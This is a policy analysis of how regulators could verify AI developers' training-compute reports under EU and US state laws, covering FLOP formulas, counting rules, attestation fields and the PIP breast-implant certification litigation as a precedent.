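# Verifying AI Developers' Training-Compute Reports: Checks of Form and Checks of Substance

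## Why training compute is reported and what it means to check a report

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that a developer uses to train an AI model. In training, computers run examples through the model, measure the error in its outputs and adjust its parameters, the internal numbers that determine how it behaves. They repeat these steps many times, and the total consists of all the multiplications and additions involved. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one calculation on numbers stored in the computer's version of scientific notation. FLOP/s is a measure of speed, the number of such operations per second. A single Nvidia H100, a common chip in AI data centres, has a peak speed of roughly 10^15 FLOP/s. Running at 40 per cent of that peak, one H100 would need about 800 years to perform 10^25 operations, and ten thousand would need about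 a month.

Several AI laws attach duties to models trained with more than a set amount of compute, called a compute threshold. Lawmakers are worried about capability and would presumably regulate it directly if they could, but nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), points out that a developer can estimate training compute in advance, because it has to reserve the machines and budget the money before a large run begins. Compute also loosely tracks capability. The study reproduces data on 231 language models in which those trained with more compute are clearly better at predicting text, though compute is a poor guide to how a model will do on any one task, and developers keep finding ways to reach the same performance with less of it. A threshold of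 10^25 FLOP also leaves most small firms out of scope, since a training run of that size costs about $7 million by an estimate the study cites. And outsiders can, at least in principle, check how much a developer used its chips without seeing how it designed the model.

The machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that compute thresholds are a poor way to govern AI. Erben and colleagues summarize her reasons: smaller models often outperform larger ones; neither 10^25 nor 10^26 has a clear scientific justification; the rules leave questions about measurement unresolved; data quality and better training methods also drive capability; and a fixed threshold becomes outdated. They accept much of this, but reply that the threshold is only meant to pick out the ten or twenty most advanced models for scrutiny, and that regulators can keep revising it (they would raise the EU's from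 10^25 to 10^26). The EU rules can also cover a smaller model that turns out to be dangerous, because the European Commission may designate it regardless of its compute. This makes the reply a fair one for the EU, but it is weaker for a law like California's, which can cover a model only on the basis of compute. The dispute matters less to someone checking the figure, because even an arbitrary threshold determines developers' obligations, so a developer close to it has a reason to understate its compute whether or not compute is a good measure of danger.

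### Which duties depend on the figure

The European Union has two training-compute thresholds. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) sets the lower one at 10^23 FLOP. A model above it that can generate language, or make images or video from text, will normally count as a "general-purpose AI model", and its provider (the EU's word for the company that puts it on the market) must then document it. The criterion is only indicative, and a model that used 10^24 FLOP but can only transcribe speech does not count. Each provider determines for itself whether its model is above the threshold and does not have to file anything if it is. It must keep technical documentation that covers the computational resources used in training, and provide it to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisor for these models, on request. Some open-source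 releases are exempt.

The higher threshold, 10^25 FLOP, is set in the AI Act itself. The Act presumes that a model above this threshold has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk. Its provider must evaluate the model, mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft and attack. The provider must also notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. Under its guidelines, the Commission expects a figure in FLOP to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25, with a description of how the provider arrived at it. It accepts an estimate that the provider honestly believes to be accurate within 30 per cent. The guidelines do not bind providers, but the Commission has said that it will base its enforcement on them. The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, with a grace period until August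 2027 for models already on the market by then, and the Commission has been able to fine providers since August 2026.

Developers under the American state laws face a threshold ten times higher and file no compute figure. California's SB 53, signed by Governor Newsom on 29 September 2025 and in force since January 2026, covers any "frontier model", meaning a broadly capable model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. Developers decide whether they meet that definition, and those that do must publish a transparency report with each new model. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the statute's text in the AGORA archive of AI laws, lists the report's required contents, including release date, languages and intended uses. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must add summaries of their risk assessments. Training compute is not on the list. So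 a developer that concludes, rightly or wrongly, that it is below the threshold publishes no report, leaving no compute figure for others to dispute.

California's legislators seem to have noticed the difficulty. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions, and must consider how far someone other than the developer could verify that a model is covered. The legislators also wrote in the act's findings that models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation, which is close to Hooker's first point.

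New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its definition of a frontier model, quoted in Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, uses the same 10^26 threshold. An earlier version also used compute to decide which developers were large enough for the heavier duties, but legislators replaced that test with the $500 million revenue threshold, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. Revenue is much easier to audit. Large developers must file a disclosure statement with a state office and renew it every two years. Of the filings in the state laws, this one comes closest to being a place to report compute. It doesn't appear to include a compute figure at present, since PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828* lists its contents as business names, addresses, owners and contacts. But the statement must contain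 "all the information required by the office", according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, so the office could perhaps require a compute figure without new legislation.

Illinois is the newest of the three. The governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois Governor signed Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315)* (2026), and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the act takes effect on the same day as New York's. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the engrossed version that one chamber sent to the other, copies California's definition and list of report contents nearly word for word, and the list again includes no compute figure. From 2028 large developers must also hire outside auditors, but those auditors will examine how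 a developer that already counts itself as covered carries out its safety duties.

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, used the same 10^26 threshold. It required developers to report to the federal government on training runs above that threshold, and companies to report the existence and location of any computing cluster with a theoretical maximum above 10^20 FLOP/s. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, ending these requirements.

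The EU's 10^25 threshold is therefore the only one of these under which a regulator receives a compute figure without having to ask. As of December 2026, neither the EU nor any of the three states has created a body that certifies compute figures, and a compute verifier with its own mandate is still a proposal. The AI Office receives figures and can demand more information about them, but it does not certify that they are right. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes an approach in California in which companies design their own risk management and public bodies verify what they claim. Those claims concern risks and how well companies manage them.

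### What a verifier could do with a report

If a legislature created a verifier, it would naturally check a compute attestation, which is a developer's signed statement of how much compute it used to train a model and how it estimated that figure. The verifier could be a public agency or a private firm, but that choice matters much less than whether its job is to check the attestation's form or its substance.

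In a form check, the verifier confirms that the attestation is complete, on time, signed and internally consistent, and that its figure is correctly calculated from the inputs it states. This requires only the attestation and the rules it must follow. In a substance check, the verifier tries to find out whether the inputs and the resulting figure are true, which requires evidence from outside the attestation. Both checks break down into steps, each of which tends to require more access than the one before.

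| Step | What the verifier does | What it works from |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Receipt | Confirms that a signed attestation arrived on time | The attestation |
| 2. Completeness | Confirms that every required item is there | The attestation and the list of required items |
| 3. Recalculation | Repeats the arithmetic and looks for contradictions | The attestation's own inputs |
| 4. Corroboration | Compares the inputs with outside records | Cloud bills, electricity data, chip purchases |
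| 5. Direct measurement | Establishes from the machines how much computation they did | Access to the hardware or its logs |
| 6. Search for undeclared runs | Looks for large training runs that nobody reported | Knowledge of who controls large clusters, and tips from insiders |

Steps 1 to 3 are checks of form, and steps 4 and 5 are checks of substance. Step 6 is a different kind of work because there is no attestation to check, and a regulator could do it without having done step 5.

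An invented case shows what the first three steps can miss. A developer trains a model on 12,000 H100 chips for 60 days, at 40 per cent of their peak speed. Multiplying the number of chips by the training time in seconds, the peak speed of each chip and 40 per cent gives about 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, well over the EU's higher threshold. In its technical documentation, the developer reports only 4,000 chips and leaves the other inputs unchanged. This lowers the total to 8.2 × 10^24, a little under the threshold, and the developer does not notify the Commission. Some months later the AI Office asks for the documentation. It arrives on time, signed and complete, and an official who repeats the multiplication gets the same total. The report passes these checks even though the true figure is three times as large.

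Training compute can also be estimated from the size of the model and the amount of data it was trained on. Erben and colleagues recommend that developers report both estimates so that a regulator can compare them. The comparison is a good way to catch honest mistakes, such as a slipped power of ten, and it makes lying more laborious. But Erben and colleagues acknowledge that it does not detect fraudulent reporting, because all of the inputs come from the provider. The developer in the example can cut its stated training data by the same factor of three, and the two estimates will agree. Exposing the false report would take evidence from another source, such as a cloud company's bill for 12,000 chips. If the developer owns the data centre, there may be no such bill, and the verifier has to look for other evidence.

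### Understated runs and undeclared runs

The developer in the example understated a run, but it could also have left the run out of its paperwork altogether. Erben and colleagues treat these as separate problems because different methods are needed to catch them. An understated run leaves a document with inputs that a verifier can test one at a time and a signature showing who vouched for them. An undeclared run, meaning one above the threshold that the developer has not reported, leaves no such document, so a verifier could carry out the first five steps perfectly on every attestation it receives and still miss the run. To find it, the verifier has to identify the companies that own or rent enough chips for such a run and ask what those chips were doing. The study suggests several ways to do this: cloud companies could be required to identify their largest customers, regulators could keep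 a map of big clusters, and employees could report violations under legal protection. It also suggests watching for models that perform suspiciously well for the compute their developers report.

The way a law sets its reporting duty affects which of the two problems a verifier will meet. Under the AI Act, a provider must notify the AI Office only if its training compute is above 10^25 FLOP. A provider that successfully understates its compute to below that threshold therefore sends no notification, and the false figure stays in its files until the AI Office asks for it. The three American states do not require a figure, so a developer that wants to avoid the law simply does not come forward. A verifier there whose mandate covered only filed reports would have nothing to check until the legislature required attestations. If only developers above the threshold had to file them, the verifier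 would check only companies that had already admitted they were covered, and would receive nothing from those with a motive to lie about it. To reach those companies, it would also need attestations from developers some distance below the threshold.

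## What a compute attestation contains and how counting rules change the figure

The central figure in a compute attestation is a product that a developer can calculate from either the machines it used or the model it built. The annex to the European Commission's 2025 guidelines gives a formula for each approach. A provider may use either formula or another method, as long as it documents the method, its assumptions and how uncertain the result is.

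### The two formulas

The hardware-based estimate is

C = N · L · H · U

where C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of chips, L is how long they ran in seconds, H is the peak speed of one chip in FLOP/s, and U is utilisation, the share of that peak which the chips achieved on average. If a developer uses several types of chip, H is an average weighted by the number of each. If the number of chips changes during training, the developer calculates each period separately and adds up the results.

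One of the Commission's examples is a language model whose developer had published a total of 370,000 chip-hours on H100s. At a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s per chip and the Commission's assumed utilisation of 50 per cent, this comes to about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. At 40 per cent utilisation, the total would be 5.3 × 10^23. Chip-hours tend to appear in other people's records, such as a cloud company's bills, whereas utilisation usually comes from the developer's own measurements.

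A chip's peak speed is higher when it stores numbers less precisely (an H100 is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones), and the Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision. A developer that trains in 8-bit and measures utilisation against the 8-bit peak could accidentally report roughly half its true figure by using the 16-bit peak in the formula.

The architecture-based estimate, for many language models, is

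C ≈ 6 · P · D

where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, the words and pieces of words into which developers split text. D includes repeats: the Commission counts a set of 61 billion tokens that a developer used 164 times as about 10 trillion. Data can matter more than size. In the Commission's examples, a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens comes to 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, while one with only 600 million parameters but 36 trillion tokens comes to 1.3 × 10^23.

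The 6 is the number of operations each parameter requires per token. In the forward pass, which makes the prediction, the computer multiplies the parameter by an incoming number and adds the product to a running sum, for two operations. The backward pass, which computes how to reduce the error, adds four more because it takes two calculations, each about the same size as the forward pass. One carries the error back to the previous layer of the model, and the other finds how much to adjust the parameter. Generating text with a finished model uses only the forward pass, so it takes about 2 · P operations per token.

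The formula ignores attention, the part of a language model that relates each token to the others in the same passage. The guidelines allow this if the model has many more parameters than one-twelfth of the number of tokens in a passage, which is true of practically every language model. That condition looks like a mistake. Kaplan and colleagues, whose 2020 paper on scaling laws the Commission cites for the formula, applied it to the model's width instead of its parameter count. Width is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token, and it is far smaller than the parameter count. In a model with a width of 8,000, attention adds about 8 per cent to the computation for passages of 8,000 tokens and roughly doubles it for passages of 128,000. Developers usually do only a small part of their training on passages that long, but a developer whose total is near a threshold ought to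 report how much.

The guidelines offer the formula only for "dense" models, which use all their parameters on every token. Many large models instead use a mixture-of-experts design, in which a small component called a router sends each token through a few of many sub-networks, the "experts". The other experts perform no operations on that token, so P should include only the active parameters, those used for each token. For example, if a model has 400 billion parameters, 50 billion of them active, and trains on 25 trillion tokens, the active parameters give 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP, below the EU's higher threshold. Counting all 400 billion would give 6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is eight times too high.

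### What the Commission counts

Before using either formula, someone has to decide which computation to count. That decision used to matter little. When the EU drafted the AI Act, 90 to 99 per cent of training compute went into pre-training, the long first run on a large mass of data, according to *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* by the research organisation Epoch AI. Developers now rely much more on other methods, some of which use a lot of compute, and a counting rule has to include or exclude each of them.

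The Commission has two counting rules. For the 10^23 threshold, a provider counts only compute that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters. For the 10^25 threshold, it counts cumulative compute, which generally includes all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities. The broader rule follows a recital of the AI Act (an explanatory passage before the articles) that lists pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning (further training that adapts a pre-trained model).

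Synthetic data is training material generated by an AI model. If the data isn't publicly accessible, the provider must count the forward passes used to generate it, including those for discarded samples. The Commission reasons that a developer who generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten needed all 100 to find them. A provider must also count the compute used to produce any existing weights (parameters) that it builds into the model, whether by merging models, averaging their weights or starting training from an older model's weights.

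The Commission lets providers leave out:

- **Recomputed activations.** To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results from the forward pass and calculate them again during the backward pass.
- **Parent models in distillation.** Distillation means training a model to imitate another one, often larger. The compute that trained the parent doesn't count.
- **Auxiliary models.** An example is a reward model, which scores the main model's answers during training.
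- **Evaluations and red-teaming.** Testers run the model, or try to make it misbehave, to diagnose problems and not to improve it.
- **Failed experiments and exploratory research.** These help the model only through what people learn from them.
- **Publicly accessible synthetic data.** A developer may be unable to distinguish it from other public data.

Recomputation can make the architecture-based and hardware-based estimates differ even when every input is right. A developer that repeats the entire forward pass performs eight operations per parameter per token instead of six, a third more. The architecture-based estimate counts only the six. If the developer reads utilisation from the chips' own counters, the hardware-based estimate will also include the extra two unless the developer removes them.

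The exclusion of parent models is the hardest to defend. The Commission gives no reason for it, and it conflicts with the general principle, since the purpose of distillation is to pass on the parent's capabilities. A developer that averages an older model's weights into a new one must count all of the older model's training compute, but a developer that trains the new model to imitate the older one counts none of it. The parent's answers are presumably synthetic data, so the provider would have to count the compute used to generate them, but this is normally far less than the compute used to train the parent. A company could train a parent with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, keep it in-house, and sell a distilled model for which it correctly reports only 5 × 10^24 FLOP. The Commission could still designate the smaller model as posing systemic risk, but only if it noticed the model. The exclusion of public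 synthetic data leaves a smaller gap, because the guidelines' wording would let a developer lower its figure by publishing the data it generated.

The Commission expects its list of exclusions to change with the technology and may amend or withdraw the guidelines, so an attestation should name the version it follows. Sources disagree on the guidelines' date, which leaves some doubt about whether they have already been amended. *EU AI Act News* (2026), a bulletin from the law firm Mayer Brown, gives both 28 April 2026 and 18 July 2026. The official publication page, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), gives 18 July 2025 and listed no later version as of May 2026. Mayer Brown also describes the same 10^23 criterion, so its dates are probably mistakes. The April date could conceivably be that of formal adoption,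 because the 2025 text was a draft that the Commission planned to adopt after translation, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025).

### A narrower rule and a wider one

The Frontier Model Forum, a body of large AI companies, proposed its own counting rule in its 2024 *Issue Brief*, a year before the Commission did. The Forum agrees with the Commission on several points. It counts operations equally at any precision and leaves out recomputation, which doesn't make a model more capable. It also leaves out discarded versions and branches of a model, reasoning that the final model doesn't explicitly contain information from them. If a developer combines separately trained models and then trains the result further, the Forum counts all the compute involved. It gives separate figures to models that only work side by side, such as a chatbot and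 a safety filter.

The Forum wants safety measures to be proportionate to a model's capabilities and reporting to be affordable. It would accept any approximations that together change the total by less than 5 per cent. If a developer made several variants of one model and each exceeded the threshold, the developer would report only the best of them in a fixed period, such as six months. The developer could use its own overall judgement to decide which variant is best, so a verifier might never see figures for the others.

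The brief doesn't mention synthetic data, parent models or reward models. A developer following it could reasonably leave out the compute used to generate synthetic data. The Forum's argument about discarded branches also seems to apply equally to discarded samples, which the Commission counts.

Stephen Casper, Luke Bailey and Tim Schreier, who proposed seven principles for compute accounting in 2025, would count much more than either. They want a developer to count all the compute it spends on a project and report it item by item. Their main concern is gaming, because a developer could move compute into any excluded activity or relabel it as that activity. They also want a rule that companies and governments would apply consistently and that doesn't deter developers from spending compute on safety. Itemising helps with this last aim because a regulator can see how much compute went into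 safety testing and subtract it.

A wider count removes some disputes, because it no longer matters whether a run was an experiment or part of training, but it creates others. Developers share research between models, so someone would have to decide whether an experiment that informed five models counts in full towards each, a fifth towards each, or only towards the first. The total would also be a worse guide to capability, because two teams could produce identical models with very different figures if one made more mistakes along the way.

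Erben and colleagues suggest a rule closer to the Commission's. They would count by default all computation that directly contributes to parameter updates in the deployed model, and allow specific exclusions under clear criteria. The default matters because developers keep inventing techniques. In self-play, for example, a model generates its own training examples by competing against itself. Most of the computation goes into playing rather than updating parameters, so a rule that counted only the updates could miss most of it.

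### One project on both sides of the threshold

A hypothetical project shows how much the figure can change without anyone lying. A developer trains the mixture-of-experts model described above, with 50 billion active parameters, on 25 trillion tokens. Some of those tokens are synthetic. The developer generated 5 trillion tokens with another company's open model, a dense one with 100 billion parameters, kept one-fifth of them, and published none. Generation takes only a forward pass, so it used 2 × 100 billion × 5 trillion, or 10^24 FLOP. The developer also abandoned its first attempt at the main run because of a design fault, ran many small trials, and trained a reward model.

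| Activity | Commission's rule (10^24 FLOP) | All project compute (10^24 FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Final training run | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Generating synthetic data | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Abandoned first attempt | 0 | 2.0 |
| Small trial runs | 0 | 0.8 |
| Reward model | 0 | 0.2 |
| **Total** | **8.5** | **11.5** |

Under the Commission's rule, the model used 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the 10^25 threshold. If the EU counted all project compute, the figure would be 1.15 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the threshold. The inputs in both columns are true, and an official who repeated the arithmetic would find no errors.

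A verifier might object to the lower figure because it thinks the developer should have counted the abandoned attempt. Electricity records and cloud bills can't resolve this, because both sides agree about what the chips did and disagree only about the counting rule. The verifier might instead suspect that the developer started the final run from the abandoned attempt's weights. If the developer did this, the Commission's rule would require it to count the extra 2 × 10^24 FLOP, raising the total to 1.05 × 10^25. Saved copies of the weights from the start of the final run might settle this factual dispute.

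To settle a dispute over a compute figure, a verifier needs authority over both the facts and the meaning of the counting rule. If it could rule only on facts, it would often be unable to change the figure even after proving its case. For example, the developer might agree that a large run took place but call it exploratory research. If the verifier could rule only on the rule's meaning, it would have to accept the developer's account of which runs failed and which weights it reused. The verifier can apply a rule that someone else has published instead of writing its own, and developers would probably trust it more if it did. The EU's arrangement is a little looser. The European Commission acknowledges that only the Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively, so a provider that prefers another way of counting can argue for it in court.

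### When to attest

A project's compute figure also changes over time. Before training, the developer has only a forecast. During training, it can measure the compute used so far but must estimate the rest. It can calculate the full figure only after training, and fine-tuning may later add to it.

Under EU law, the two-week period for notifying the Commission can begin before training ends. The recital reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 52* explains that developers can know before then that a model will exceed the threshold.

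Erben and colleagues propose an even more definite point, the moment before pre-training when the developer commits the resources. A contract or an internal reservation of chips is evidence of the date, and the regulator has the whole training period to prepare. The drawback is that training may not go as planned. Utilisation may be lower than expected, or the developer may decide halfway through to generate far more synthetic data. Erben and colleagues also think the law needs to make clear what counts as reasonable certainty that a model will exceed the threshold. Otherwise a developer whose forecast is slightly below the threshold can wait to see whether the model exceeds it.

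Waiting until the running total reaches the threshold avoids false alarms and gives the verifier logs to examine instead of plans. But notice may come only days before the run ends, and the total can be too low if the developer hasn't yet added the compute used to produce synthetic data or inherited weights. An attestation after training is the most accurate and the easiest to test, but it is the least useful for managing risk because the model already exists. Some of the records may also be missing by then.

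The obvious solution is to require a forecast when the developer commits the resources and a final attestation after training, with an explanation of any large difference. The developer would also need to update the forecast if a decision changed the expected total. In the invented project, the developer could honestly forecast 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP and not notify. If it later decided to restart from the abandoned run's weights, it would know that day that the total would exceed 10^25 FLOP, and its two weeks to notify would begin. To check whether the notification was on time, a verifier would need the date of that decision as well as the final figure.

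### The fields of a checkable attestation

Providers now send their notifications to the Commission through EU SEND. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* state that this platform ensures the confidentiality, integrity and authenticity of submissions. The fields below would go further than the figure and description that the EU expects. No law requires the full list, but each field provides information needed for the formulas, the counting rules or the deadlines.

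| Field | What the developer should state | What a verifier can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The model, its version, the responsible company and the person signing | Tie the figure to one model and one signatory |
| Counting rule | The rule and version followed, with any approximations | Judge each item by the right standard |
| Itemised compute | Every activity in the project, including those left out of the total, with a reason for each exclusion | Recalculate the total under another reading of the rule |
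| Hardware inputs | Type, number and location of chips, dates of use, peak speed, numerical precision, and utilisation with the method of measuring it | Repeat the hardware-based estimate and look for outside records |
| Model inputs | Total and active parameters, training tokens including repeats, and length of passages | Repeat the architecture-based estimate |
| Inherited weights | Any earlier model or abandoned run whose weights the developer reused | Find compute from before the final run |
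| Synthetic data | The model that generated it, the tokens generated and kept, and whether the data is public | Add the cost of generation where the rule requires it |
| Uncertainty | The likely range of the total and the inputs responsible for it | See whether the range includes a threshold |
| Dates | When the developer committed resources, started and finished training, and first expected to exceed a threshold | Check whether the notification was on time |
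| Supporting records | Which contracts, bills, logs and saved weights support each input, and who holds them | Ask for specific evidence |

Developers will probably resist the itemised list most, because it reveals how much they spend on research, and a regulator would have to keep it confidential. But a total on its own hides the developer's choices about what to count. If the verifier in the example saw only "8.5 × 10^24", it would not know to ask about the abandoned run.

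## Verification limited to form

No regulator yet runs form checks on training-compute reports, but the fields and deadlines described above are enough to infer how such a check would work.

### The check step by step

The verifier first confirms that the company exists, that the signatory has authority to bind it, and that the figure belongs to one version of one model. These checks catch a missing signature or a total that combines several models, but not a developer that describes one model and sells another. A hash of the weights would help detect that substitution. It is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file, so an inspector could later test whether the model on the market is the one in the attestation.

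The verifier then checks whether the attestation arrived on time. The arrival date is one of the few facts it knows first-hand, but the dates it compares this with come from the developer. Suppose the law allows two weeks, as in the EU, and a developer files on 30 March. If the developer writes that it learned on 3 March that its model would exceed the threshold, the filing is late. If it writes 20 March, the filing is on time, and the verifier can't tell which date is true.

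The verifier also confirms that the developer has stated its method, its assumptions, what it left out and how uncertain the total is. A developer that reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP with a margin of 30 per cent discloses that the true figure could be as high as 1.17 × 10^25, which is above the EU's higher threshold. At this step, however, the verifier establishes only that an explanation exists. If the developer writes that it left out a large run because the run was exploratory research, the field counts as complete even if that description is false.

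Redoing the arithmetic catches more than one might expect. Besides simple slips, it finds inputs that contradict each other: 4,000 chips running for 60 days make 5.76 million chip-hours, so an attestation that also gives a total of 17 million has a mistake in it somewhere. The two formulas for training compute provide another test. Setting them equal and solving for utilisation gives

U = (6 · P · D) / (N · L · H)

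The developer in the first example trained on 12,000 H100s for 60 days but reported only 4,000. If it does not reduce its reported training tokens to match, the numerator of the utilisation fraction stays at about 2.5 × 10^25 while the denominator falls to 2.05 × 10^25, which gives a utilisation of about 120 per cent. No chip can run faster than its peak speed, so at least one input must be wrong. If the developer also divides its reported training tokens by three, utilisation returns to 40 per cent and the contradiction disappears.

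Comparing the attestation with the developer's earlier filings is a form check in a slightly looser sense, since the verifier still reads only the developer's own documents. Under the Commission's counting rule, a model that started from an older model's weights can't have a lower total than the older model. Two attestations can't both be right if each assigns all of the same cluster to a different model for the same month. A final figure far below the earlier forecast needs an explanation. The comparison isn't possible for a first-time filer, and it won't expose a developer that has understated every run in the same way.

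The verifier then accepts the attestation, asks for a correction or rejects it. A sensible rule is to ask for a correction when something is missing or contradictory, and to reject when nobody has signed, when the developer has used the wrong counting rule, or when it doesn't answer. However, asking for a correction can show a developer which part of a false report to change. Once told of the problem, the developer with the impossible utilisation could reply that someone mistyped the number of training tokens. If the new version is consistent, a verifier that checks only form has to accept it. The verifier should at least keep every version, because an investigator may later want to know why the reported number of tokens fell by two-thirds.

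### The case for stopping there

The most obvious advantage of checking only form is its low cost. A competent official with a spreadsheet could probably finish a check in a day or two, and if the threshold covers only the ten or twenty most advanced models, as intended in the JRC study, one small office could handle all of them. But the small number of models also makes deeper checks affordable. A $100,000 examination would add less than 2 per cent to the cost of a 10^25 FLOP training run, which is about $7 million, and a much smaller percentage to the cost of the largest runs.

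Predictability is a better reason to limit verification to form. A developer can run the whole check on itself before filing, and two officials given the same attestation should reach the same result, which leaves little to appeal. Companies that have to plan a product launch around a regulator's decision are right to value this. But a dishonest developer can also run the check in advance and adjust its inputs until they pass.

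A form check also limits how many people see confidential information. The itemised attestation is already sensitive, and a verifier that went further might ask for contracts, logs or code. This is a serious concern, but the risk depends on the evidence requested. A cloud company's bill for chip-hours reveals almost nothing about how the developer designed its model. The need to protect secrets is a much stronger reason to start with evidence of that kind and keep it confidential than to request no evidence at all.

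Few people outside the companies that carry out large training runs understand them. A form check hardly needs that expertise. Some substance checks would need it, particularly those that measure what the machines did, but others are ordinary bookkeeping. For example, an accountant can compare the number of chips in an attestation with the number on an invoice.

The strongest argument for a form-only mandate is that it keeps responsibility with the developer, who knows how much compute it used better than the verifier ever will. If the verifier vouches for the number, the developer can blame the verifier when it turns out to be wrong. When the verifier confirms only that the paperwork is in order, the signatory alone answers for the truth of the report and faces the penalty for a false statement. A form check also makes it easier to hold the signatory responsible, because it replaces a vague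 assurance with specific claims about chips, dates and tokens, which a prosecutor who later obtains the real records can prove false.

Detecting a false report is difficult because somebody has to obtain the real records. Suppose that staying below a threshold saves a developer $10 million, and that the fine for a false attestation is $50 million. A developer that considers only money will lie if it puts the chance of discovery below one in five. Once the reported inputs agree with each other, a form check adds almost nothing to that chance. Any deterrence has to come from elsewhere, such as employees who talk or a regulator that investigates. A legislature could raise the fine, but this might deter few false reports because the chance of discovery could be very close to zero.

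### A certifier that saw the right papers

European product law has already dealt with the question of how far a certifier may rely on what a manufacturer shows it. The manufacturer of a high-risk medical device needs a CE mark to sell it in the EU. To get one, it must hire a notified body, an organisation that a member state has designated to assess such products. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants, hired the German testing company TÜV Rheinland as its notified body.

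The Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a judgment of France's highest civil court, recounts TÜV's certification of PIP, a maker of silicone implants. TÜV approved PIP's quality system, meaning its procedures for design, manufacture and final inspection, in October 1997, and certified the design of the implants in March 2004. The design file named a gel made by Nusil as the filling, but PIP had been using a different, unapproved gel since October 2002. French inspectors discovered this in March 2010, and PIP went into liquidation two weeks later. Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses PIP la Cour de cassation ordonne un nouveau procès* reports that TÜV carried out thirteen checks at PIP's premises between 1997 and 2010 without finding a breach of the rules.

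Elisabeth Schmitt, who had received PIP implants in Germany in December 2008, sued TÜV for €40,000. She argued that TÜV would have discovered that PIP wasn't using the approved silicone if it had looked at PIP's delivery notes and invoices. The German courts asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what a notified body has to do. According to the facts set out in the Court's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017), TÜV made eight visits between 1998 and 2008, all announced in advance, and never inspected business records or had the implants examined.

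The judges found that the medical devices directive required a notified body to inspect the manufacturer's premises and return periodically. The directive also allowed the body to make unannounced visits, order tests and demand any information it could justify needing, but the body had no general duty to arrive unannounced, examine devices or read business records.

The court rejected several parties' argument that these powers were therefore optional. A notified body had to suspend, restrict or withdraw a certificate if the manufacturer no longer met the requirements and did not correct the problem, and this duty would be "a dead letter" if the body could ignore evidence that something was wrong. The body therefore had "a duty to be alert", and had to take all necessary steps when it had evidence that a device might not comply. The court added that notified bodies do this work to protect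 the devices' users, but it left the conditions under which those users can claim compensation to national law.

### One rule and two outcomes

Schmitt lost her case in *Auslegung der Medizinprodukterichtlinie* (2017), where the Bundesgerichtshof, Germany's federal court of justice, accepted the lower court's finding that TÜV had no reason for suspicion before December 2008. PIP had switched its production line to the approved process before each announced inspection and had shown the inspectors only documents about the approved silicone. Her lawyers pointed to an American warning from 2001, but it concerned implants filled with salt water, and TÜV had learned of it only in 2011. They also argued that the product itself gave grounds for suspicion, because silicone implants are dangerous and swapping the gel was easy and hard to notice. The judges replied that a product's general danger is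 not evidence about a particular manufacturer, even for devices in the highest risk class.

The French courts took longer to decide and contradicted each other. A commercial court in Toulon held TÜV liable in 2013, and an appeal court in Aix-en-Provence cleared it in July 2015. The Cour de cassation applied the Schmitt judgment and overturned that ruling in October 2018, as Jones Day's *French Supreme Court Clarifies Surveillance Obligations of Notified Bodies* (2019) explains. In 2021 the appeal courts in Aix and Paris both found against TÜV. TÜV's lawyer protested that the Paris decision contradicted both Schmitt and a Versailles ruling from that January, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Implants mammaires, le certificateur TUV reconnu coupable par la cour d'appel* (2021).

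The French rulings rested on quite different facts from the German ones. TÜV's auditors had said that checking the supply of raw materials was one of the first steps of an audit, and they had examined PIP's purchasing department during audits between November 2004 and February 2009. PIP deleted its purchases of unapproved gel from the purchasing database but left the entries for Nusil gel unchanged. Those entries showed that purchases of Nusil gel collapsed from 2002 and that PIP bought none in 2004, when it made about 20,000 implants. The Cour de cassation agreed that this was an obvious anomaly and should have led to an unannounced visit. Such a visit would have exposed the fraud, because PIP's staff hid the unapproved gel only when they knew that auditors were coming. Asking Nusil how much gel it had delivered would also have confirmed that PIP was using something else.

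TÜV objected that the comparison was harder than it looked, because an auditor would have had to pick out one gel from a long list of materials, separate one type of implant from the rest of production, and allow for old stock and cancelled orders. It also argued that PIP's implants had ruptured about as often as other manufacturers' from 2002 to 2007. Both points deserve some weight, because a slightly low figure in one year could have had an innocent explanation, but a figure of zero is harder to explain unless PIP had a very large stock of gel.

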